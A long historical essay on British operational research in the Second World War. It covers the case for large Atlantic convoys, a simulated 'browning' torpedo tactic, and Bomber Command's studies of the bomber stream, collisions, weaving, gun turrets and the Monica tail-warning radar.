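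The Navy could also keep the density the same and use fewer escorts. The Admiralty's rule came close to doing this. It assigned 1.8 times as many escorts to a convoy of 60 ships as to one of 20, while the perimeter grew by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A U-boat would therefore have had about the same chance of getting into either convoy and would have sunk about as many ships, so each ship in the larger one would have run about a third of the risk.

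American figures support the emphasis on escorts. Packs sank 0.88 ships per U-boat when a convoy had up to four escorts, 0.75 when it had five to nine and 0.34 when it had ten to 15. The earlier table is harder to explain, because large convoys did no worse than smaller ones with the same number of escorts, although their escorts must have been more thinly spread. This may be partly chance and partly because escorts patrolled some distance outside the convoy, and that distance did not have to grow with the convoy. If a convoy measures three miles by two and its escorts keep two miles out, they guard a line about 23 miles long. Doubling the number of ships lengthens the line to about 27 miles, an increase of 18 per cent, while the perimeter of the convoy itself grows by 41 per cent.

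To see how the effects combine, suppose the Navy has 180 merchant ships and 36 escorts, and a convoy of 30 merchant ships with six escorts loses one ship on average. The table uses the simple geometry and assumes that the same number of U-boats attack each convoy they find.

| | Six convoys of 30 | Three convoys of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts per convoy | 6 | 12 |
| Length of perimeter (relative) | 1 | 1.41 |
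| Density of escorts (relative) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Ships lost, if size does not affect sightings | 6 (3.3%) | 2.1 (1.2%) |
| Ships lost, if sightings rise with the cube root of size | 6 (3.3%) | 2.7 (1.5%) |

Halving the number of convoys reduces the expected loss from six ships to three, and the denser escort reduces it further. Alternatively, the Navy could give each large convoy eight or nine escorts, accept the loss of three or four ships, and have about ten escorts left for other work.

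Pooling ships into larger convoys also concentrates air cover. The American analysts assumed that ten merchant ships and one escort became ready each day, and that aircraft could fly a total of 12 hours of escort a day. They calculated that a ship in a convoy of 60 would face 26 per cent of the risk it faced in a convoy of 30, and that a ship in a convoy of 90 would face only 9 per cent. For the convoy of 60, size alone reduced the risk to 69 per cent, the extra escorts cut that by a quarter, and the longer air cover halved what remained. Air cover therefore contributed most, but its estimate is also the weakest, since the analysts admitted that the exact shape of their air cover curves rested on "indirect and devious reasoning".

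All these calculations depend on how many U-boats attack each convoy. With half as many convoys at sea, the Germans might be able to send twice as many U-boats against each one they found, which would cancel the gain from having fewer convoys to find. In the past, packs that attacked convoys of 45 to 54 ships had averaged 5.2 U-boats, barely more than the 5.1 for convoys of 25 to 34. But the Germans had assembled those packs while convoys of all sizes were sailing, so no one could tell from the records what they would do with the spare U-boats once every convoy was large.

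Large convoys also delayed cargo, because ships waited longer for a convoy to form and then crowded the ports when they arrived. In another American example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships. When convoys have 90 ships, its time in port rises to 20 days and its round trip from 25 days to 30, so it delivers about a sixth less cargo. That loss is worth accepting only when U-boats are sinking a great many ships.

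### Persuading the Admiralty

U-boats were sinking a great many ships in the autumn of 1942. More air cover would have helped, but the Navy could not count on getting it soon, so Blackett's team looked for a quicker remedy. The team had been studying how much protection escorts and aircraft gave, and through that work it found the difference between large and small convoys. *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII* (Lloyd, 2021) includes a chart from a February 1943 paper by Blackett, showing how the number of ships sunk per U-boat varied with the number of escorts.

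Blackett knew the Admiralty would be reluctant to act on the loss figures alone, so his team spent several weeks gathering more evidence, including captured U-boat crews' accounts of how they attacked. According to McCue, the statistics came first, and another analyst supplied the reasoning about area and perimeter only later. Because that reasoning was made to fit known figures, it was weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, but it gave the Navy a reason to expect that convoys larger than any in the records would also be safe.

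Before settling on his recommendation, Blackett also asked himself which size of convoy he would want his children to be in if they had to cross the Atlantic. This added no evidence, but it let him check whether he believed his figures enough to act on them.

The Admiralty gave way after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument" and issued new orders in the spring of 1943. Convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. The process took roughly half a year, from the search for quick remedies to the new orders.

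The Navy could have had the answer much sooner. Early in 1918 the Admiralty printed a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, but nobody acted on it. David Waters, a naval staff historian, recounts in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (2023) that he found the analysis in the Admiralty vaults after the Second World War.

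Waters was also puzzled by figures from 1918 showing that Mediterranean convoys had lost ships at exactly twice the rate of Atlantic convoys. Some years later he mentioned this to W. E. Dawson, a physicist in the same building, who replied that the loss rate varies inversely with the number of ships in the convoy. Waters checked his files and found that the Atlantic convoys had averaged 15 ships and the Mediterranean ones 7.5. U-boats in 1918 attacked singly and usually sank one ship in a successful attack, so halving the size of a convoy would double the loss rate.

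The match is suspiciously close, since the two seas must have differed in more than convoy size. Still, the figures would have been a strong hint to Blackett's team. Waters believed the team could have established the rule within hours, early in 1942, if anyone had known about the records in the basement below. He added that English and Dutch naval commanders in the age of sail had known the value of large convoys from experience. If so, Blackett contradicted the Navy's doctrine at the time but agreed with much older naval practice.

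### What larger convoys achieved in 1943

Convoy losses fell dramatically after the change, as McCue writes, but so much else changed that spring that nobody can say how much of the reduction came from convoy size. According to *Numbers are Essential*, the Allies sent many extra escorts to the North Atlantic between late March and early May, partly by suspending the Arctic convoys to Russia. They created six support groups that could go to help any convoy under attack. Two new squadrons of very-long-range aircraft joined the only one already operating there, and escort carriers began providing air cover in mid-ocean.

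Any one of these could have cut losses substantially. In the autumn of 1942, the American analysts compared days when a threatened convoy had air cover with days when it had none. U-boats torpedoed 1.75 ships a day when there was no air cover, and 0.60 when there were an average of four sorties a day, each spending about two hours with the convoy. The packs were about the same size in both cases.

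One of the decisive battles of that spring was fought over ONS 5, a convoy of about the size the Admiralty had always preferred. It left Liverpool in April 1943 with 42 merchant ships, and as many as 55 U-boats took part in the operation against it. The U-boats sank about a dozen ships, but in the fog on the last night the escorts could use radar to find U-boats whose crews could not see them, and the Germans lost seven boats. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, considered the battle a defeat and blamed the escorts' new radar. Aircraft were also catching U-boats as they crossed the Bay of Biscay. The Allies sank 42 U-boats in May, and Dönitz temporarily withdrew the rest from the convoy routes.

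The stronger evidence for large convoys therefore comes from records made before the change, when convoys of different sizes crossed in the same months under similar conditions. The improvement afterwards adds little to that evidence. Larger convoys may also have made the new escorts and aircraft more effective by giving them fewer groups of ships to protect. If so, it makes little sense to ask how many ships each measure saved on its own.

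### What if the U-boats had fired from long range?

The case for large convoys depended on U-boats continuing to attack as they had in 1941 and 1942. The most successful German captains, known as aces, slipped past the escorts, often on the surface at night, and fired at chosen ships from close range. The Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Division had already considered a different method of attack in a September 1940 paper. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) describe that paper in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* and test the idea with a computer model.

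The paper called the method "browning", from "firing into the brown", which means shooting into a mass of targets without picking one out. A U-boat would stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of the convoy and fire at the convoy as a whole. The paper estimated that, against a convoy of 45 ships, 70 to 95 per cent of torpedoes fired roughly from the side would hit a ship. The electric torpedo that the aces preferred could run only 5,500 yards at 30 knots, but Germany also had a steam-powered one that could run 13,000 yards.

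In browning, a U-boat fires at the convoy without trying to get past the escorts, so their density does not matter. Seen from the side, a convoy four times as large is twice as deep, which leaves fewer gaps between the ships and makes a torpedo about twice as likely to hit a ship. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that a ship in such a convoy, though half as vulnerable to aces, would be twice as vulnerable to browning.

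That comparison holds the total number of U-boat attacks fixed and ignores the advantage of having fewer convoys to find. If that advantage holds, each convoy meets the same number of U-boats whatever its size. A ship in the larger convoy then has an eighth of the risk from aces, because half as many U-boats get in and the convoy has four times as many ships. It has half the risk from browning, because twice as many hits are spread over four times as many ships. The larger convoy is more dangerous only if it attracts a pack more than twice as big. The hit rate also cannot double if it is already 70 per cent. Browning would therefore have removed much of the benefit of large convoys, but whether it removed all of it would have depended on how many more U-boats Dönitz could gather against each one.

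To estimate how much damage browning could have done, Lloyd and colleagues simulated the battle over SC 107, a convoy of 42 merchant ships that U-boats attacked in November 1942. Their model included each ship's position and the number of hits it could take before sinking, from one for a cargo such as iron ore to four for timber or oil. It also gave each torpedo's course a random error, typically with a standard deviation of about 2,000 yards at a range of 10,000 yards. After adjusting the model to reproduce the results of the real attacks on the night of 1 November, they replaced the real U-boats with two lines of eight, one on each side of the convoy. Every boat fired four torpedoes at the convoy's centre within about a minute. They ran this attack 100 times at each angle they tested.

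| | Actual attacks on SC 107 | Simulated browning |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats present | 14 | 16 |
| Torpedoes fired | 32 | 64 |
| Ships sunk | 15 over four days | 29 in one attack |
| Ships sunk per U-boat present | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Ships sunk per torpedo fired | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Browning sank about 70 per cent more ships per U-boat. Lloyd and colleagues had deliberately chosen one of the aces' best results for comparison, so the improvement over an average battle might have been larger. Zigzagging would not have helped a large convoy much. Even a sharp turn just after the U-boat fired would have moved the convoy's centre by at most 300 yards, as seen from the side, and reduced the chance of a hit by about 1 per cent.

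As the last row of the table shows, a torpedo was no more likely to sink a ship in the simulation than in the real battle. The simulated U-boats sank more ships because each fired four torpedoes, whereas the real ones fired an average of 2.3 and three of the 14 fired none. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that all 16 boats could get into position and fire before the escorts reacted. This assumption is plausible for SC 107, whose escorts mostly lacked working radar and could not see surfaced U-boats at night. It would have been much less plausible by May 1943.

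Independent evidence suggests that U-boats were wasting opportunities. Lloyd and colleagues traced 238 torpedoes that ten U-boats carried on 17 patrols between November 1942 and June 1943. The crews fired only 12 per cent of them. Another 47 per cent came home unused or sank with their boats, even though those boats belonged to packs that attacked a convoy.

The simulation does not show that large convoys were especially vulnerable. In a second test, browning typically sank most or all of TM 1, a convoy of only nine tankers, but U-boats had sunk seven of them in the real battle. Lloyd and colleagues do not claim great precision, though they think sinkings could have risen by at least some tens of per cent, enough to give Germany a temporary success but not to win the Atlantic war.

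Browning, or firing at no ship in particular, was simpler than what the aces did, and German destroyers used a version of it against an Arctic convoy in 1942. Lloyd and colleagues give several reasons why the U-boats never adopted it. Dönitz insisted on directing packs by radio from the shore, and in 1939 he had rejected having a local commander, who could have told all the boats to fire together. Germany also had no equivalent of Blackett's team. German scientists worked on torpedoes, decoys and camouflage, but Dennis Haslop, in a recent history, found no sign that they had modelled battles between packs and convoys. Such models might have shown that browning was less wasteful than it looked.

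Lloyd and colleagues also blame the German cult of the ace. The navy celebrated captains who broke into convoys alone, and firing from a safe distance would have looked like cowardice. The cult's influence is harder to establish than Dönitz's preference for control, which he described in his memoirs, but it would help explain why the tactics changed so little even as the aces died and novices replaced them.

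A second British paper, from Blackett's directorate, identified the same weakness in how packs fought. Its unnamed author suggested putting each pack under its most resolute captain, who could order simultaneous attacks and see which commanders were holding back. He also proposed a massed night attack from ahead to overwhelm the escorts at one point. The Navy could have countered that attack by moving most of its escorts to the front of the convoy. Browning was harder to counter, because U-boats could fire effectively from many positions along either side.

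So more than two years before the Navy adopted large convoys, people at the Admiralty knew of a German tactic that would weaken the case for them. The loss records covered only past attacks, so they could not show how likely the Germans were to use it. If Dönitz had adopted the tactic, the obvious response would have been to return to smaller convoys, but that would have given the U-boats more convoys to find. The new support groups would also have been less useful, because the Navy had designed them for battles that lasted several days, and a pack that fired together and scattered might have been gone before they arrived.

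## Keeping night bombers close together

Until 1942, British night bombers mostly flew to Germany separately, and each crew chose its own route. Bomber Command's operational research section advised sending them all along one route in as short a time as possible, which became known as the bomber stream. The reasoning resembled the case for large convoys, but here much of the resistance came from the crews, who feared colliding in the dark.

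### How the stream overloaded the German defences

The Germans defended the approaches with a belt of zones called boxes, running from Denmark towards Paris. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the official history of the Royal Canadian Air Force, describes how an interception worked in 1942. One radar followed a night fighter circling a beacon in its box, and a second followed a single bomber. The ground controller watched both as coloured dots on a screen and directed the fighter to a point about a mile behind the bomber and slightly below it, where the fighter's own radar could take over. A fighter that reached the edge of its box without attacking had to turn back.

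Each controller could handle only one interception at a time. Suppose an interception took ten minutes and 300 bombers had to cross the belt. If they all crossed one box over four hours, its controller could attempt 24 interceptions. If they crossed it in 90 minutes, he could attempt nine. If they spread out over three boxes for four hours, the three controllers could attempt 72.

In the autumn of 1941, as losses to these fighters rose, the air staff at Bomber Command asked the new section whether concentrating the bombers would help. The scientists compared losses on similar raids against similar targets in similar weather, and found strong signs that it would. According to the RAF's official history, they recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour should reach the target when the moon was down, and at least 80 when it was high. The higher figure presumably allowed for fighters that could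 find bombers by eye in moonlight. Fifty an hour is one bomber every 72 seconds, but it seemed a lot at the time, and headquarters ordered it "with some trepidation". By the end of the war the command achieved densities ten times as high.

By May 1942 British intelligence had worked out how the boxes operated, including that each could handle only one interception at a time. This and the casualty figures persuaded Sir Arthur Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command in February. The section was still working on the question, and *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command* (Kelly's History) lists its May 1942 report on how concentration along the route affected losses. Crews could also now keep to a common route more easily because Gee, a new radio navigation aid, could fix an aircraft's position to within a few miles.

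Concentration also helped crews reach the target. In July 1942 the section reviewed 12 attacks on Essen and found that crews who got to the aiming point were hit so hard that weaker crews had little encouragement to follow. Later crews found it easier to press on as an attack became more concentrated, so the section recommended higher concentration. *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (Wakelam, 2011) quotes Harris's instruction to send the report to the bomber groups and brief crews from it before the next Essen raid.

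Wakelam uses such minutes to argue that Harris and his staff took scientific advice seriously. Dyson's *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) repeated his complaint that Dickins never challenged Harris. The Essen report can't settle this, because Harris already favoured concentration by then.

### The collision forecast for Cologne

Harris planned to send 1,000 bombers to a single city on one night in May 1942. He asked the section how many would collide or drop bombs on each other if they crossed the target at 1,000 an hour, and he needed an answer immediately. The scientists forecast that there would be at most one collision an hour and that bombs would hit other aircraft about five times an hour.

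They based the collision figure on past raids, which had no recorded collisions. Because a collision takes two aircraft, the number of collisions per hour rises with the square of the number of aircraft arriving per hour. If earlier raids had crossed their targets at 50 aircraft an hour, for example, the new raid would be 20 times as dense and produce 400 times as many collisions an hour. One collision an hour at the new density would mean one every 400 hours at the old density, or one every 20,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft). A long enough record without collisions therefore put a rough upper limit on the risk.

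The obvious weakness was that nobody in England would have known about a collision that destroyed both bombers over Germany. But some aircraft survive collisions, and none had come home with damage from one, so few collisions had probably gone unrecorded.

For falling bombs, the scientists directly calculated the chance that a bomb and an aircraft would be in the same place at the same moment. They had no time to account for details such as the spacing between bombs from one aircraft, but their formula gave results close to those of more elaborate formulas developed later.

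The raid, on Cologne, lost one aircraft through collision. The plan allowed 90 minutes for the attack, so the forecast limit was about one and a half collisions, or three aircraft. One raid was a weak test of the forecast, because even if such raids had averaged four collisions, about 9 per cent of them would have had one or none.

Forty-one of the 1,047 bombers failed to return, a loss rate of 3.9 per cent. Harris had thought he might lose 60, and Churchill had been prepared to accept 100. The stream was no more than 20 miles wide and crossed only eight boxes. German controllers managed just 25 interceptions, while hundreds of pilots and radar operators had nothing to do.

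The loss rate was slightly higher than on earlier raids on Cologne, but lower than the average for clear, moonlit nights, which is the fairer comparison. The last and densest wave lost only 1.9 per cent. Density can't explain all of that low rate, since the city's guns had weakened by the time the wave arrived. On the other hand, the force included many crews from training units. Over this raid and two more of about the same size in June, those crews had a loss rate of 5.1 per cent, against 3.4 per cent for the regular bomber groups. The overall figures therefore probably understate how well the stream protected experienced crews.

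The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, a later part of the same history, records that losses to fighters rose again in the autumn of 1942 as the German air force learned to deal with the stream. But that autumn the section used navigators' logs to reconstruct how closely the bombers had flown on certain raids, and found that fighters were still more likely to intercept them when they were more spread out.

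### Why crews feared each other more than fighters

Whenever crews flew in the bomber stream, they saw other bombers nearly hit them, but they almost never saw a fighter. The German night fighter force was tiny compared with Bomber Command, and some of its pilots attacked from below, where the bomber's crew could not see them. Most crews shot down by fighters never came back to describe the attack. According to Dyson, crews therefore feared collisions more than fighters and tried to keep out of the stream.

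Reuben Smeed, who ran the section's work on bomber losses, thought the crews were wrong but had been too busy to collect the evidence. When Dyson joined the section in July 1943, aged 19, Smeed asked him to become its expert on collisions. Dyson began with a formula that physicists use for colliding particles:

collision rate for one bomber = density of bombers × average relative speed × collision area

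The collision area is the area within which another bomber's centre must pass for the two aircraft to touch. For two bombers of the same size, one above the other, it is twice as long and twice as wide as a bomber seen from above, so it has about four times the area. The formula assumes that neither crew sees the other in time to turn away, which Dyson thought was probably true at night.

Dyson estimated from crew reports that bombers moved up and down at an average of 40 miles an hour, but this could be wrong by a factor of two. His estimate of their density could be wrong by a factor of ten, because most navigators could not tell how far they had strayed from their route. When he gave every factor its highest plausible value, the formula put losses from collisions at 1 per cent of sorties. Together, the two errors could reach a factor of 20, so his middle estimate must have been about 0.05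 per cent or a little less. The formula was almost useless for prediction, but it showed that collisions could not be the main cause of losses, which were usually around 5 per cent of sorties.

Crews often reported seeing an explosion followed by two burning objects falling, which they took for collisions. Dyson thought most of them were single bombers that had broken in half after gunfire hit them. He trusted only records of collisions over England and of bombers that had survived a collision and returned from Germany. He investigated each of the returning cases and threw out one in which two light Mosquito bombers had bumped into each other while their pilots played at dogfighting over Munich. That left seven collisions between heavy bombers.

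Dyson recalled that fatal collisions over England outnumbered non-fatal ones by three to one. If the same ratio held over Germany, the seven non-fatal collisions there implied 21 fatal ones, which would have destroyed 42 aircraft. Bomber Command had flown about 60,000 sorties in dense streams by then, so the loss rate from collisions would have been 42/60,000, or 0.07 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that crews were as likely to survive a collision over Germany as over England. A bomber damaged over Germany had much further to fly home, which would make the true figure higher. But a crew over England might bail out of an aircraft that it would have tried hard to fly home from Germany, which would make the figure lower. Dyson could not measure either effect and ignored both because they worked in opposite directions.

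He was confident that the estimate was right to within a factor of two, which was optimistic because chance alone could account for an error that large. With only seven cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 3 to 14, which corresponds to losses of 0.03 to 0.14 per cent even if the three-to-one ratio was exactly right.

The RAF's official history rejects the step Dyson relied on, concluding that collisions over Britain were no help because they were few and happened in very different conditions. Better evidence came in the autumn and winter of 1944, after the Allied armies had reached the German border and large streams often flew over Allied-held territory. The section then found that 64 per cent of the aircraft involved in collisions over enemy territory had gone missing, whereas Dyson's ratio implies 75 per cent. If the 14 aircraft in his seven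 collisions were the 36 per cent that survived, about 25 others were lost, and his estimate falls to 0.04 per cent.

The section's own reports were more cautious and gave upper limits instead of best estimates. The last column here compares each figure with a total loss rate of 5 per cent.

| Cause of loss | Basis | Share of sorties lost | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Dyson's formula, highest values | 1% | 20% |
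| Collision | Dyson's count of survivors | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Collision | Section's earlier reports | At most 0.2% | At most 4% |
| Collision | Section's report on April 1944 to January 1945 | At most 0.25% | At most 5% |
| Falling bombs | Section's study, begun in March 1943 | At most 0.1% | At most 2% |

Total losses fell during 1944, so collisions may have made up more than 5 per cent of them by the end of the period. Apart from that, the figures are more consistent than they seem, because a true rate of 0.07 per cent is well below a limit of 0.2 per cent.

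Collisions destroyed fewer bombers than fighters did, but Harris still needed to know whether flying closer together would save more aircraft than it destroyed. Each bomber's risk of collision rises in proportion to the density of the stream, so at Dyson's rate, doubling the density would increase collision losses by 0.07 per cent of sorties. That would be worthwhile if it cut other losses by more than about one part in 70. At the section's limit of 0.2 per cent, it would have to cut them by more than one part in 24. Even this was a modest requirement if the section was right about how much concentration reduced interceptions.

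Harris accepted the argument and ordered the streams to close up. The section had sent its report on falling bombs to the groups, where it eased the crews' fear of being hit and made it easier for the air staff to insist on tighter streams. The crews' fear of collisions was harder to remove. One of Dyson's first jobs was to draw pictures of the cloud of Window, the strips of aluminium-coated paper that bombers dropped to confuse German radar. Smeed's team wanted the pictures to show crews that the cloud protected them only while they stayed in the stream, and that they should not fly home alone after bombing.

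The same kind of calculation did not always favour flying close together. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, scientists found that collisions would be negligible in the planned precision bombing but might be a serious problem among the aircraft towing gliders. On the night of the landings, the towing aircraft flew with their navigation lights on, even though this would have made them easier for the Germans to see.

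### Weaving to avoid gunfire

Bombers also raised their risk of collision by weaving. To spoil the aim of anti-aircraft guns, many pilots turned repeatedly and changed height by up to 1,000 feet. In Dyson's formula, the collision rate is proportional to the bombers' speed relative to each other, so a crew that weaved twice as fast would double that part of its risk.

In October 1942 members of the section attended Army Operational Research Group trials, which found that weaving made little difference to an aircraft's chance of being hit. Harris already doubted the value of weaving because his crews were bombing badly, and he asked the section to investigate. On 5 May 1943 he told his groups that evasive action over a heavily defended target was "meaningless".

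He gave several reasons against weaving in his letter, which the Government of Canada's history quotes. A pilot who turned away from shells bursting ahead was just as likely to fly into others. Violent turns kept gunners from seeing or hitting an attacking fighter, and a heavy bomber could not outmanoeuvre a well-flown fighter anyway. Weaving also made accurate bombing impossible, so crews had to return to the same target.

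This last reason could matter more than the risk on any one flight. Suppose a raid loses 5 per cent of its bombers whether or not they weave, but weaving halves the number of bombs that hit the target. To do the same damage, the command must fly twice as many sorties, and so it loses twice as many aircraft. But a crew that cared only about getting home that night could reasonably weave if it thought weaving helped even slightly.

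Harris sounded more certain than his evidence justified. He wrote that weaving saved no aircraft, but later in the same letter he looked forward to better bombing "if in fact we find that evasive action does not pay". The trials had taken place in Britain, away from German guns. He also rebuked crews in the letter for negligence and lack of determination, which may have made his tactical advice harder to accept. The section's report later went out as a tactical memorandum, with an exception for bombers caught in searchlights, whose crews had better reason to think the guns were aiming at them.

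### Firing first at night fighters

Crews and commanders also believed that a night fighter would turn away if the bomber fired first. No. 5 Group, one of Bomber Command's groups of squadrons, particularly encouraged crews to do this. After the command began using Window in July 1943, more German fighters patrolled on their own around the target, and fights between bombers and fighters increased, especially in No. 5 Group.

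The section compared No. 5 Group with No. 1 Group over two four-month periods, one before No. 5 Group adopted its aggressive policy and one after. Looking at No. 5 Group alone would have mixed up the effect of the policy with that of the new German tactics, which affected both groups. No. 1 Group was also a reasonable choice because both groups' monthly loss rates average about 3.1 per cent in the Government of Canada's table of losses for February to July 1943.

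The scientists concluded that firing too readily had increased the risk of attack. They also found that a small but growing number of bombers were being hit by fire from other bombers, mostly because gunners had mistaken them for fighters. They recommended warning crews not to fire at aircraft they had not identified, and asked for every effort to find a way to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

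The stream made such mistakes more likely. If 30 fighters were flying among 600 bombers, about 95 per cent of the aircraft a gunner might see would be friendly. Monica, a radar in the bomber's tail that warned of aircraft behind, also could not distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so in a dense stream its warning sounded almost continuously.

The comparison between the groups can't show why No. 5 Group suffered more attacks. Gunfire may have revealed the bombers' positions, or the group may have flown to more dangerous targets in the second period. But the risk to other bombers was justified only if the policy prevented attacks, and the section found no sign that it did.

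### Fighters inside the stream

Window disrupted the system of controlled interceptions that the bomber stream was designed to overload. On the first night it used Window, over Hamburg, Bomber Command lost only 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. But German controllers soon stopped trying to track individual bombers and sent fighters to find their own targets. Dyson recalled that the loss rate was back to about 5 per cent within a month.

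The section first responded by recommending even greater concentration, which would shorten raids and give the fighters less time to gather. It had found that raids lasting more than 35 minutes lost a larger share of their bombers, and that aircraft at the rear were in more danger than those in front. The planned rate rose from 10 to 30 aircraft a minute over the target.

By early 1944, however, many fighters were getting into the stream on the way to the target. Once there, a fighter could attack one bomber after another without a controller directing it to each. Many people now doubted whether the bombers should fly together at all. The section replied that spreading them out would make them easy targets for controlled fighters again. It calculated that controlled fighters had once shot down about as many bombers, out of a similar number, as the free-ranging fighters were shooting down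 now.

The scientists recommended splitting the single long stream of bombers into several smaller forces, keeping each one compact, and sending them against different targets. The Germans would then have to guess where to send their fighters, and a fighter that found one force would not have found all of that night's bombers.

The section had already argued much of this. It had long worried that the raids were becoming predictable, and in an earlier memorandum it had proposed either small separate forces or two widely spaced routes to the same target. It had also recommended more diversions, more jamming of German radar and radio, and an end to the flares that marked the route, which the scientists thought helped the Germans more than the bombers. According to the RAF's official history, headquarters saw the value of these ideas but did not want to change tactics until it was satisfied that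 the old ones no longer worked. Harris ordered the change only after several raids with heavy losses.

The scientists were partly responsible for the delay. They had been studying German radio traffic after every raid, but had not plotted the fighters' movements on the same maps as the bombers' routes. When they did so in early 1944, they could see how the fighters were reaching the stream. According to the official history, they would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if they had drawn these maps earlier.

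The new tactics also let bombers spread out on the way and still arrive together. In June 1944 the section proposed two ways for 300 aircraft to attack the Ruhr on short summer nights. In both, six waves of 50 would take different routes across a front of about 300 miles. The waves could attack one after another, or all within 12 minutes, which would put 25 aircraft a minute over the target. Harris approved both.

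Apart from two raids in March 1944, on Berlin and Nuremberg, in which the command did not use the new tactics, the loss rate fell steadily after the change. The Berlin raid is poor evidence against the old tactics, because an unusually strong wind also disrupted it. Selected crews measured the wind and radioed their readings back for the other navigators to use, but some did not believe their own readings and their reports arrived late. The later improvement is also poor evidence for the new tactics, because the bombers turned increasingly to nearer targets in France and Belgium that spring, and after the Normandy landings they could use radio countermeasures on a much larger scale.

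## Removing gun turrets and other advice that failed

Harris accepted most of the section's advice on how his bombers should fly, although sometimes late. Smeed and Dyson also wanted the command to remove two gun turrets and their machinery from every heavy bomber. The two gunners would have stayed home, cutting the crew from seven to five, but the command kept the turrets. Dyson wrote in 2006 that the lighter bombers would have flown 50 miles an hour faster and spent much less time over Germany, and that the change might have saved thousands of men.

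### The case for leaving the gunners at home

The possible gain was large. Suppose a bomber cruised at 200 miles an hour with its turrets and 250 without them. It would spend a fifth less time over Germany. If its risk was proportional to that time, a loss rate of 4 per cent would fall to 3.2 per cent, and a crew's chance of surviving a tour of 30 operations would rise from 29 to 38 per cent. For every 100 sorties, the number of men in the lost aircraft would fall from 28 to 16, because fewer bombers would go down and each would carry two fewer men.

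All this assumes that the turrets gave no protection. If removing them made each hour over Germany more than 25 per cent more dangerous, the command would lose more bombers than before, and the five men left aboard each one would be at greater risk. The command would still lose fewer men in total until the increase in danger reached 75 per cent, because each bomber would carry fewer of them.

The claimed gain in speed also looks too high. The power an aircraft needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so flying 25 per cent faster takes about 1.95 times the power. A bomber that flew at 200 miles an hour would have had to lose nearly half its drag to reach 250 on the same power. Two turrets are unlikely to have caused that much drag, even allowing for the weight saved by removing them. A gain of 20 miles an hour would have cut the time over Germany by only 9 per cent.

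Smeed and Dyson thought the turrets were useless because gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. Smeed regularly interviewed evaders, the about 1 per cent of shot-down airmen who landed in occupied Europe and made their way back to England. Most evaders told him they had no warning before a burst of cannon fire hit and the aircraft fell apart around them.

These interviews were obviously biased because they covered only crews whose gunners had failed. If a gunner saw a fighter in time for the pilot to escape it, his crew flew home and Smeed had no reason to interview them. Gunners certainly saw some fighters, since the Air Ministry reports that top-turret gunners fired an average of 235 rounds per combat. According to 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*, fighters damaged 1,728 bombers that the command did not count as missing. Gunners may have saved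 some of those crews.

### Monica and the value of experience

Dyson's other evidence came from comparing the losses of experienced and inexperienced crews. He had originally developed the method to find out whether Monica, the tail-warning radar, saved lives. Crews disliked its false alarms, which sounded over the intercom, and usually switched it off so that they could talk to each other.

Dyson could not measure Monica's effect simply by comparing bombers that had it with bombers that did not. The command fitted it mostly to Halifaxes, which usually had higher loss rates than Lancasters, the other main heavy bomber. Halifaxes also flew on less dangerous operations. If, to use invented figures, Halifaxes always lost 6 per cent and Lancasters 3 per cent, the bombers with Monica would have a higher loss rate even if Monica had no effect, because more of them were Halifaxes.

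| | With Monica | Lost | Without Monica | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifaxes | 300 | 18 | 100 | 6 |
| Lancasters | 100 | 3 | 300 | 9 |
| Both types | 400 | 21 (5.25%) | 400 | 15 (3.75%) |

Dyson treated each type of aircraft on each raid as a separate group, because the bottom row alone would wrongly suggest that Monica was dangerous. Suppose a group of *N* bombers includes *m* with Monica and loses *L* altogether. If Monica had no effect, about *mL*/*N* of the lost bombers should have carried it. In the example, that is 18 Halifaxes and 3 Lancasters, exactly the numbers lost with Monica.

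He then added up the differences between actual and expected losses across all the groups, and added up the variances to see how large a total difference chance could easily produce. The standard formula for the variance in one group is *m*(*N* − *m*)*L*(*N* − *L*) / *N*²(*N* − 1). In the example the variances total 6.4, so an excess or shortfall of about 2.5 aircraft, the square root of 6.4, would be unremarkable.

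In the real figures, bombers with Monica had suffered slightly more losses than expected, by less than one standard deviation. Dyson concluded that Monica was worthless and that the crews had been right to switch it off. But if most crews had switched it off, he was measuring the effect of fitting Monica to a bomber, which is weak evidence about whether it would have helped a crew that listened to it.

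In July 1944 the British discovered a better reason for distrusting Monica, when a German night fighter landed in Suffolk by mistake. It carried a receiver called Flensburg, which let it home in on Monica's transmissions. The Germans had recovered a Monica set from a crashed bomber early in 1943, and some of their night fighters had carried Flensburg since early 1944. Crews who had switched Monica off because of the noise had also prevented these fighters from homing in on it.

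Crews were also right about the summer sky. Planners assumed it was dark enough to fly over enemy territory once the sun was 12 degrees below the horizon, but losses rose in the summer and crews complained that the northern sky was too light. According to the Air Ministry, the section found that the planners' method of calculating darkness was wrong. It also found that a fighter pilot looking towards the twilight could see a bomber's silhouette from much further away than usual, while the bomber's crew, looking away from it, could see the fighter only slightly better than on a normal night. Crews could judge the sky and Monica's false alarms for themselves, but they had no direct experience of what had killed other crews.

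Dyson next tested the command's belief that crews became safer with experience. Officers told new crews that things would get better after the first few operations, which helped morale when only about a quarter of crews were completing a tour. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same raids and found no difference in their loss rates, but the command never accepted the finding. Dyson and Smeed took it as support for removing the turrets, since practised gunners seemed to save no more bombers than novices.

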